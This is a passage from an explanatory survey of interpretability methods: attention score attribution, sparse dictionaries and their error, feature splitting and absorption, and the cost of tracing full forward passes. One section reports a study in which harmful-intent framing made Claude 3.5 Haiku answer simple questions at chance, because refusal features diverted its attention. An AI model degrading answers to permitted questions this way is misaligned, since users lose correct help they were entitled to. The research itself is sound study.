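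The same heads seem to help check the statement "18+5=23". They respond to a feature for numbers five apart. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first calculates 23 and then compares it with the answer given. Nor did they find clear evidence in the banana case that the model first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Both accounts are preliminary, and the researchers don't know how many other properties the heads can check.

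### What the decomposition leaves out

QK attribution explains a score, but a head's attention weights depend on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 4 and the only other token a score of 2. Softmax then gives "Sally" a weight of about 0.88. If the other token's score rises to 4, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.5, even though the feature pairs that produced the score for "Sally" haven't changed. A researcher can also list the feature pairs at the other positions, including those that reduce attention, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

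They also left the effect of word order for later work. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should probably attend to the most recent one. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key calculations according to each token's position. Position then affects the score without appearing as a feature in the residual stream, so the formula needs adjusting.

The labels for heads are also limited. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt they studied, and generally expect it to have other roles on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for investigating those roles, which shows how a head behaves across a wide range of text.

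### How harmful intent changes an answer

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied QK attribution to a behaviour that matters for safety and tested the result on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions written for the study. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

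With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would achieve, so the harmful framing makes the model unreliable but doesn't make it choose the wrong answer every time.

The researchers considered three explanations:

- The framing might change which answer the model represents as correct. This was mostly not so, because the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases.
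- The heads that select an answer might still attend to the right option, with a later layer reversing the choice. But these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the problem arises earlier.
- Features related to refusal might interfere with the heads' attention. The QK attributions supported this explanation.

One query feature is active in ordinary text when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative, so the researchers call it "refuse and redirect". Suppressing just this feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The narrower test is more informative because suppressing a refusal feature everywhere could improve the answers for reasons unrelated to attention.

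The refusal feature lowers the attention score by interacting with key features for harmful phrases. The researchers found almost no interaction between it and the "correct answer" feature. In one of the answer-selecting heads, the interaction between the harm and refusal features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs.

Suppressing the harm features on the right answer did not consistently restore accuracy, as it should have if this were the whole mechanism. Strengthening them on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that several features, spread over many layers, may represent harm. They also found that the refusal feature interacts with reconstruction errors in ways they could not characterize.

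Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. But the study does show that a refusal can work by changing where a model looks, a step that the original attribution graphs leave out. The researchers don't know how the mechanism arose. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful framing.

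### Making attention easier to trace

QK attribution takes a model's heads as they are, but they may not be convenient units. Some researchers have looked for simpler structure within them. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 through features that heads use to pass information to one another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. A head's score is high when the query and key align in one of them. ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, uses a single forward pass to find the signals that cause a head to attend to a token, without patching or a replacement model.

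Another option is to train the model further so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did with GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of the attribution along an average graph edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original. The time to compute a graph fell from several hours to several minutes. However, these graphs explain the retrained model, which may not attend to the same tokens for the same reasons as the original.

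### Replacing attention with sparse parts

Researchers have also tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. In an April 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic described multitoken transcoders, whose features can read from one position and write to another. Each feature combines the attention patterns of the model's own heads, so a single feature can capture a mechanism spread over several heads. But because these patterns come from the original model, the feature doesn't explain how they arose.

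Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, goes further and replaces an attention layer's heads with a large number of small ones, few of which are active at any position (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2025). Each small head writes in a single direction, much like a transcoder feature. The researchers could not simplify the QK circuits as much, because performance dropped significantly with fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They kept the original number of dimensions and had groups of small heads share the same QK weights. They suggest that deciding where to look may be inherently multidimensional.

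The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed Lorsa and, according to its *Llamascopium* project page, combined it with MLP transcoders in February 2026 to form what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users make graphs with such a model for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3. The graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends.

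A third design replaces the queries and keys themselves. The researcher nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses three kinds of transcoder to replace all the attention and MLP components of GPT-2: one for the QK circuit, one for the values that heads copy, and one for the MLP layers. The QK part consists of two transcoders per layer, one for queries and one for keys. For head $h$, they reconstruct the score as

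$$\hat{s}^{\,h}_{ij} = \frac{\hat{q}^{\,h}_i \cdot \hat{k}^{\,h}_j}{8}, \qquad \hat{q}^{\,h}_i = b^h_Q + \sum_m z_m(x_i)\, u^h_m$$

with a similar sum for $\hat{k}^{\,h}_j$. The number 8 is the square root of the head size, 64. The activation $z_m$ of a query feature is the same for every head in the layer, but the feature has a separate output vector $u^h_m$ for each head. This makes it possible to follow one feature's effect on several heads.

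Only about 10 to 20 features are active per token, though later layers need more. A head therefore has about 100 to 400 feature pairs for each pair of positions, instead of the 40,000 in the earlier example. A person could inspect that many, provided the transcoders reproduce the attention patterns well.

The main uncertainty is whether they do, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. A commenter on *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, an earlier post on a similar approach, raises this problem of compounding errors and also warns that features might mix a token's position with its meaning. The commenter proposes measuring how much of each feature's activity is explained by position alone. If that share is close to 0% or 100% for every feature, position and meaning are cleanly separated.

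So far, researchers have replaced attention completely only in small models such as GPT-2 and the smaller Qwen-3 models. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku come from decomposing the attention scores of its existing heads, which doesn't require a replacement that can run on its own. The standard tracing method, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, still neither replaces attention nor decomposes its scores.

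## How much of the computation do the graphs leave out?

Attribution graphs leave out attention patterns and some of what the MLP layers do, even though transcoders are meant to explain those layers. Part of the MLP layers' output ends up in error nodes, features that matter because they are inactive don't appear, and the features that do appear often don't match the concepts in their labels.

No single figure measures how much of the computation the graphs leave out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that three figures measure different things and can't replace one another: reconstruction error, the share of a graph's influence that starts at error nodes, and the share of prompts with a satisfying explanation.

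### Where a trace stops

An error node has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In the original model, the error depends on the text, but researchers calculate its value for a given prompt by subtraction and have no formula linking it to earlier features.

Larger dictionaries (sets of learned features) reduce these errors, but even the largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained still made substantial errors. The errors are also uneven. On one prompt with garbled text, almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes. Later tokens had readable features, but the researchers couldn't trace where those features came from. They suspect that the CLT did badly because the text was so unlike its training data.

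Less exotic text can cause a milder version of the problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) took autoencoders trained on web text, tested them on other kinds of data, and found that their error on code still contained useful structure. The clearest cases involved features that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web text. An autoencoder with a low average error may therefore still miss useful structure in an unusual prompt.

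### What the errors contain

If the errors consisted only of features that the dictionary hadn't learned yet, a large enough dictionary would remove them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, they tried to predict the error with a fixed matrix $B$:

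$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

An unlearned feature adds its direction to both the activation and the error. If features are nearly orthogonal, a matrix $B$ can recover the unlearned ones from the activation. The part of the error that $B$ predicts could therefore consist of unlearned features, while the rest, called nonlinear error, probably contains fewer of them.

The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

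As the autoencoders grew, the predictable part shrank. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant if the number of active features did. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives their fitted curve for the share of variance that an autoencoder with $n$ features leaves unexplained:

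$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

The curve gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation, and a different method might get below it.

The evidence that the predictable and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind is modest. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the predictable error unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear error were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

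The floor may come partly from structure spread over many dimensions at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers a simplified case in which a signal is spread evenly over $k$ dimensions and a code may use only $K$ orthogonal directions. It proves that the code captures at most about $K \log k / k$ of the signal. With 50 active features ($K$) and 4,000 dimensions ($k$), that is roughly a tenth.

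Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the autoencoder error. A slower search for the best combination of existing features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. They also predicted the error from the autoencoder outputs of the preceding attention and MLP layers, which explained up to about 10% of it. In a graph, these predictions could give an error node a few incoming edges.

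Training autoencoders on a narrower subject also reduces their error, but mainly the linear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders only on clinical text and got smaller errors than with general-purpose ones, though a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. All these experiments used autoencoders, not CLTs, so their percentages don't apply directly to attribution graphs.

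### Features that matter because they are off

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features. This keeps them manageable, since nearly all of a CLT's millions of features are inactive on any given prompt, but it assumes that only active features contribute to the answer.

The graphs leave out inactive features, but a model's output can depend on a feature being off, as with the "can't answer" features in Haiku. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat format adds 3 to such a feature's input and "known answer" features subtract 4. The total is −1, so the feature stays off. The model answers because of that −4, but the graph includes neither the "can't answer" feature nor the edge that suppressed it.

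Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph and calculate its inputs like those of any other, provided they know which feature to add. They can look for candidates with a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, such as the Jordan and Batkin prompts that revealed the "can't answer" features. If a feature is active on one prompt and inactive on the other, the second prompt may be suppressing it.

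Comparing two prompts in this way works only if the researcher already suspects that familiarity with the name matters. If both prompts named Jordan and only the sport differed, the "can't answer" features would be largely inactive in both. Ameisen and colleagues expect contrastive pairs to be important in many analyses, but acknowledge that needing a hypothesis loses one of the main advantages of circuit tracing, that researchers can explore a graph without one.

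They suggest a search that needs no such guess. Researchers could ablate the active features and see which inactive ones become active. This limits the search to features "one ablation away" from being active. In the invented example, ablating the "known answer" features would raise the total from −1 to 3 and reveal the suppressed feature. But if two separate groups each subtracted 4, removing either one would leave the total at −1, and the search would miss the feature.

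### Features that split

In the "during" test, no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary represents one concept with several narrower features. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts more. Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, for example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L", and both are easy to recognize.

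However, a split doesn't necessarily reflect a distinction in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data from two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features scored better on the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity than the best dictionary with two. Training can therefore reward finer features even when the data has no finer structure.

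Splitting also makes it harder to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, because the mechanism may involve different features on each. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of generalization they found in Haiku as a lower bound.

### Features with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding to certain cases because a more specific feature covers them instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S" but was inactive on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also carried the first-letter information.

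To check that the model used the first-letter information in the "short" feature, researchers ablated the feature, which strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When they first removed the component of the feature that represents "starts with S", ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The cause is the pressure for sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" applies to 25% of inputs and "short" to 5%, all of which also start with "S". If each feature has an activation of 1 whenever it applies, the average total activation is

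$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

If the "short" feature writes both directions and the general feature stays off for that word, the average falls to

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25$$

Both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues used the same frequencies in an experiment with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. A CLT's penalty also depends on the length of the decoder vectors. This reduces the second arrangement's advantage but doesn't eliminate it, as is also true for features that write to several layers.

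In an attribution graph, absorption could make one mechanism look like two. A graph for spelling "sharp" might contain a "starts with S" node, while a graph for "short" might contain only a node for the word itself.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the autoencoders' size or sparsity didn't solve it. They measured it only for first letters, with thresholds they set by hand, so the rates may not hold for other concepts.

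Adding features to shrink the error nodes can make the remaining nodes less trustworthy. SAEBench, a benchmark that compares more than 200 autoencoders, found that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except one. However, dictionaries that are too small merge concepts that often occur together.

### Nested dictionaries

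The exception in SAEBench was the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It has several nested sets of features, and training requires each set to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it:

$$L = \sum_j \big\|x - \hat{x}^{(m_j)}\big\|^2, \qquad m_1 < m_2 < \cdots$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, with the usual limit on the number of active features. If the smallest set contains a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" feature has to be active on the word "short", or that set's reconstruction gets worse. General concepts therefore tend to end up in the smaller sets and details in the larger ones.

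Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,000 features came first on five of SAEBench's eight measures, although their reconstruction was only average for their level of sparsity. A later audit, which did not test absorption, advised against using two of the eight measures.

The design has since spread to larger models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the autoencoders use Matryoshka training. *How does My Model Fail?* (2025) adapts the same training to transcoders for a classifier that detects physically implausible images.

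Nesting features doesn't guarantee the right hierarchy. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that Matryoshka training keeps the general feature intact, under the extra assumption that the smallest set learns that feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) observes that Matryoshka autoencoders don't indicate which specific feature belongs under which general one, and that matching features by similarity can produce false pairs. The useful features may also differ between training runs, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Researchers therefore still have to show that the model itself uses the hierarchy.

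### High scores and wrong labels

The completeness and replacement scores depend on edge weights and on which nodes are error nodes. Changing a feature's label from "Texas" to "cattle ranching" would leave both scores the same. Inactive features don't affect them either, and a graph full of absorbed features could score perfectly.

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't settle what the features are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction $v$. In a simplified version of the proof, the activation is $av$ with $a$ positive, and the dictionary has two features whose directions tilt away from $v$ on opposite sides:

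$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. Adding the two gives $2\cos\theta\; v$, so activating both at $a / (2\cos\theta)$ reproduces the activation exactly. Any angle below 90° works, and so does any choice of $u$. There are infinitely many perfect dictionaries, and some pairs of them have almost no directions in common. A penalty on activity would favour a single feature along $v$, but an autoencoder that merely limits the number of active features to two or more has no reason to prefer it.

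Ameisen and colleagues made several plausible mistakes in labelling addition features, none of which would have changed a graph's scores. They mislabelled the "6 + 9" feature because of the text that followed it in their examples, and had trouble distinguishing features for rough sizes at different levels of precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers just because those numbers were common in the data.

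People also find patterns in features that mean nothing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) in which annotators looked at the sentences with the highest values along various directions in BERT, an earlier language model. They found a pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Automated scores have a similar weakness. When Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept some of an autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values, its features still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training.

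Interventions are a better check if they include a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares each group of labelled features with the same number of random features from each layer, chosen from outside all the labelled groups. If changing the random features has the same effect on the output, the experiment does not support the label.

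## What would it take to trace a whole forward pass of a frontier model?

Nobody has traced a complete forward pass of a frontier model, partly because it would take so much work. Researchers would have to train transcoders for the model, compute a graph for the prompt, handle the graph's size and interpret it. Some of these steps need only computing time, which a large company can buy, but the others depend on how much a person can take in.

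### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimated what it would take to train CLTs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models on H100 data-centre processors, assuming they run at half their maximum speed.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 |

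On a machine with eight H100s, the smaller run would take about a day and the larger one about 20 days.

The cost rises steeply partly because deeper models need more decoder vectors per feature. In a model with $L$ layers, a feature in the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, so the average is $(L+1)/2$. If the CLT has $N$ features, spread evenly over the layers, and the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the number of weights is about

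$$P \approx N d \left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

where the 1 stands for the encoder vector. The smaller Gemma model has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, so a CLT with 2 million features has about 67 billion weights, roughly 25 times as many as the model itself. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have about 9 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which gives $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ operations, close to the published estimate.

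Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has 30 million features, on about 16 billion tokens. They didn't publish how much compute this took, and Anthropic doesn't publish the model's depth or width. If both matched those of the larger Gemma model, six times the features and over five times the tokens would take about 32 times the compute, or 123,000 H100 hours. A company that trains frontier models could pay for that without difficulty, but a university would struggle. Their CLT still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

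Storage is also a problem, because training a CLT requires activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues trained one with about a million features on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. The activations for its 300 million training tokens would have filled about 20 terabytes. Lower precision and compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes, though the lower precision introduced a 12.5% error. Without compression, the activations for 16 billion tokens would fill more than 1,000 terabytes, even for a model this small.

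These computing requirements could be reduced. Most of the computation goes into decoding, and a simple implementation multiplies every feature by its decoder vectors even though nearly all the activations are zero. Once few enough features are active, Draye and colleagues' software looks up only those features' vectors. Ameisen and colleagues did not use this approach in their own training, but estimated that such methods could reduce the number of operations by a factor of up to $L/2$. They also suggest that all features might share one learned transformation between each pair of layers, instead of each needing its own decoder vector for every later layer.

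Researchers outside the companies are short of trained transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen write that the lack of open transcoders for large models has kept large-scale work on feature circuits scarce.

### Computing and storing the graph

Computing a full graph takes one backward pass for each active feature, so researchers usually compute only part of it. They start from the output and work backward, tracing the most influential features found so far before any others. Features they haven't reached yet count as errors.

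Hanna and Ameisen's cap of 7,500 features kept the time per graph to a minute or two at most. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) capped features at 8,192 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or roughly 90 words. They name the amount of computation required as their method's main limitation.

A rough calculation shows how much a full graph would contain. Suppose that $F = 235$ features are active per token, the average for the largest Haiku CLT, and that they are spread evenly over the layers. An edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one, and never from a later token to an earlier one. Almost any two features at the same position therefore have one possible edge. Two features at different positions have one only if the feature on the earlier token is also in the earlier layer, which is true of about half of such pairs.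 A prompt with $T$ tokens then has about

$$\frac{F^2}{4}\, T(T+1)$$

possible edges.

| Tokens in the prompt | Feature nodes | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,350 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 23,500 | 139 million |
| 10,000 | 2.35 million | 1.4 trillion |

These figures are illustrative rather than measured. They leave out error nodes, and many of the possible edges would have weights close to zero. A cap of 7,500 features would include every feature in the 10-token graph, about a third of those in the 100-token graph and 0.3% of those in the 10,000-token graph.

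Ten thousand tokens, or about 7,500 words, is not unusual for a model that reasons at length or works through a set of files. The full graph for a prompt of that length needs 100 times as many backward passes as the graph for a 100-token prompt, and each pass covers 100 times as much text, so the total computation grows at least 10,000-fold. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which would leave 235,000 if the same fraction held for such a long prompt. The graph would still not explain the attention patterns, which depend on pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features.

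### Reading it

Even for short prompts, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that tracing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would take better methods and perhaps help from AI.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, and they use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do it instead. The model first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, called supernodes, and assigns the rest in batches of 50. Finally, it merges supernodes that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with 585 features about 60 cents.

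Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read the description of a supernode, or group of features, and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with automatic groups of similar size, while chance was 10%. When it had to pick texts that activate a group, it scored about 82% with both. These tests show that the descriptions fit the groups, but not that the traced model uses each group as a unit.

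A more concrete test used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained the relevant features but the method failed to group them, and in the last, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

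The capitals task is easy to annotate because researchers already know which step to look for and the step has a name. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found. The method also ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and position. A stronger annotator than GPT-5 mini might do better on arithmetic, but it would still need that information. Patel and colleagues tried the method on only one traced model.

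Patel and colleagues also looked for interesting graphs without a hypothesis. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model narrow them down to ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that it represented the river before naming it, much as Haiku represents a rhyme in advance. Annotating all 1,000 graphs would cost about 50 dollars, at 5 cents each, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours.

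At the same rate per feature, labelling all 2.35 million nodes of the 10,000-token graph would cost about $2,400, which is affordable. Grouping so many nodes is harder. In a diagram with 100 supernodes, each would have to cover an average of 23,500 nodes. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on every feature in the 15 pruned reference graphs, the supernodes averaged about 26 features.

Another option is to use graphs without reading them. He and colleagues calculated statistics for each graph, such as the number of active features and the influence of error nodes, and trained a classifier to predict from them whether a line of generated code was wrong. The classifier can flag a line but doesn't explain what went wrong. Given one wrong and one correct line of Python, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 80% of the time, while methods based on the model's confidence did little better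 than chance. A classifier trained on Java scored only 55% on Python. Another language model labeled the lines and was instructed to mark every line after a mistake as wrong, so the classifier may partly detect how far into a program a line comes.

### Why many graphs don't add up to a model

Reading graphs for thousands of prompts would still not explain the whole model. The edges in each graph depend on attention patterns and normalization factors recorded on one prompt, and the same concept may involve different features on another. Only the virtual weights between features stay the same across prompts, and interference makes most of those hard to interpret.

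The large number of virtual weights makes interference worse. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that even beyond the 99.9999th percentile of positive weights, some weights linked features that were never active together in their sample of text. A CLT with 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs of features, so the top millionth would still contain 450 million connections. Some of the links that appear unused may matter in text too rare to appear in the sample.

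Their correction for co-activation is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). The invented numbers below show its effect on three connections into the same target. The average in the third column gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active.

| Connection | Virtual weight | Source's weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature, never active with the target | 4 | 0 | 0 |
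| Weakly connected feature, often active with the target | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Feature that always switches the target off | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The inhibiting feature has a real effect but disappears along with the unrelated one. The weakest connection ranks highest. In Haiku, the links through which "known answer" features inhibit "can't answer" features could disappear the same way.

Keeping all the large negative weights wouldn't solve the problem. If a source feature and a target feature are never active together, the source may be suppressing the target, or the two may belong to unrelated subjects. To tell which, a researcher would have to find text on which the target would have been active if the source had been inactive.

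Virtual weights are much easier to interpret within a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues took the Haiku features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit addition problems, and most of the connections between them made sense. They could do this because they could run every problem, but nobody can list every prompt that calls for a refusal or a medical judgement.

Virtual weights leave out the information that attention heads move between tokens. Including it would take a separate set of weights for every head, more sets for chains of heads, and an explanation of what each head attends to and when.

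### Is finding the smallest circuit feasible?

A researcher might avoid some of this by looking for the smallest circuit that produces a given behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of this search are intractable in general. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a unit. In one version, the task is to decide whether some set of at most $u$ neurons can by itself reproduce the network's output on a given input.

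A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ sets of neurons, so checking them all is infeasible for any realistic $n$. Adolfi and colleagues showed that many circuit-finding problems are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The problems remain hard even for shallow networks, and many remain hard even if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

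Less ambitious goals are feasible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The output is the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel out, which leaves $x_2$.

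| Type of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ shows why testing components one at a time can mislead. Removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, because their only effect is to cancel each other.

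A quasi-minimal circuit is quick to find. Suppose a program removes components in a fixed order. The circuit works at the start and fails once everything is gone, so at some point removing one more component must break it. By repeatedly halving the range, the program can find such a point among a million components in about 20 checks, but the resulting circuit may consist mostly of components that do nothing useful. Testing each component once takes a million checks, and repeating this until every remaining component is essential can take on the order of a trillion.

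Each check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to prove that circuits in standard vision networks match the full network over a continuous range of inputs, not just on a sample. In these networks, even tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling.

Worst-case hardness means that an algorithm must be slow on some networks. The search could still succeed on a real language model, because trained models may have regularities that keep them from being among those networks. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-hard problems because those instances have regularities too. Adolfi and colleagues analysed the worst case because so little is known about which regularities to assume. They also proved that researchers can convert some of the hard queries into well-studied problems, for which good heuristics exist. But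 they also point out that current methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the model, and they take this as a sign that the difficulty is real.

Building an attribution graph doesn't require solving the hard problem of finding the smallest circuit. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by influence and cuts the list at a threshold. This is fast however the network is built, but a smaller explanation may exist.

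### What compute and AI labour could change

More money and better software could largely solve the training problem, at least for companies that already train frontier models. Those companies could also pay for much larger graphs. Tracing the most influential features first reduces the computation needed to explain one output, but this shortcut doesn't work for a complete account, which would need computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

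AI models can take over much of the labelling and grouping. They could probably also design and run interventions on thousands of prompts instead of the few that researchers test now. This would show much more clearly how often a traced mechanism recurs and how often predictions based on it fail.

More compute and labour would not fix a graph that describes the model wrongly. Annotators can't recover what an error node hides or what the graph omits about attention, and they can't stop the local replacement model's predictions from drifting away from the original model's over many layers. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but split concepts into more features, and the autoencoder experiments suggest that some error would remain at any dictionary size.

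Length is a separate limit, because if the computation on a long prompt depends on millions of features, any explanation short enough for a person to read has to leave most of them out. An AI system could process the whole graph and answer questions about it, and Ameisen and colleagues mention that features may one day only need to be interpretable to AI. People would then need to check the system's answers, most obviously by testing its predictions on the original model.

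The count of 2.35 million nodes also depends on the choice of units. In the study of how Haiku counts characters, a position on one curve replaced ten separate features. Nobody knows how much of the rest of a forward pass would shrink in the same way.

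## Would different units of analysis remove the barriers?

Error nodes, split features and absorbed features all come from the dictionary that researchers train as a substitute for the MLP layers. Some researchers therefore trace the model's own neurons. Others train new models with connections sparse enough to interpret, and still others split a model's weights into simpler parts.

### Circuits made of neurons

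Arora and colleagues traced circuits in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using neurons as the graph's nodes, which avoids training a transcoder. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP layer's output, so the graph needs no error nodes.

Neurons had looked much worse than autoencoder features in earlier comparisons. Arora and colleagues say one reason is that researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as their "neurons", but each coordinate mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

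The other reason was the usual attribution method, which averages gradients at several points between two prompts and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass. Like a local replacement model, it freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators. It also freezes part of each neuron. Llama's neurons are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

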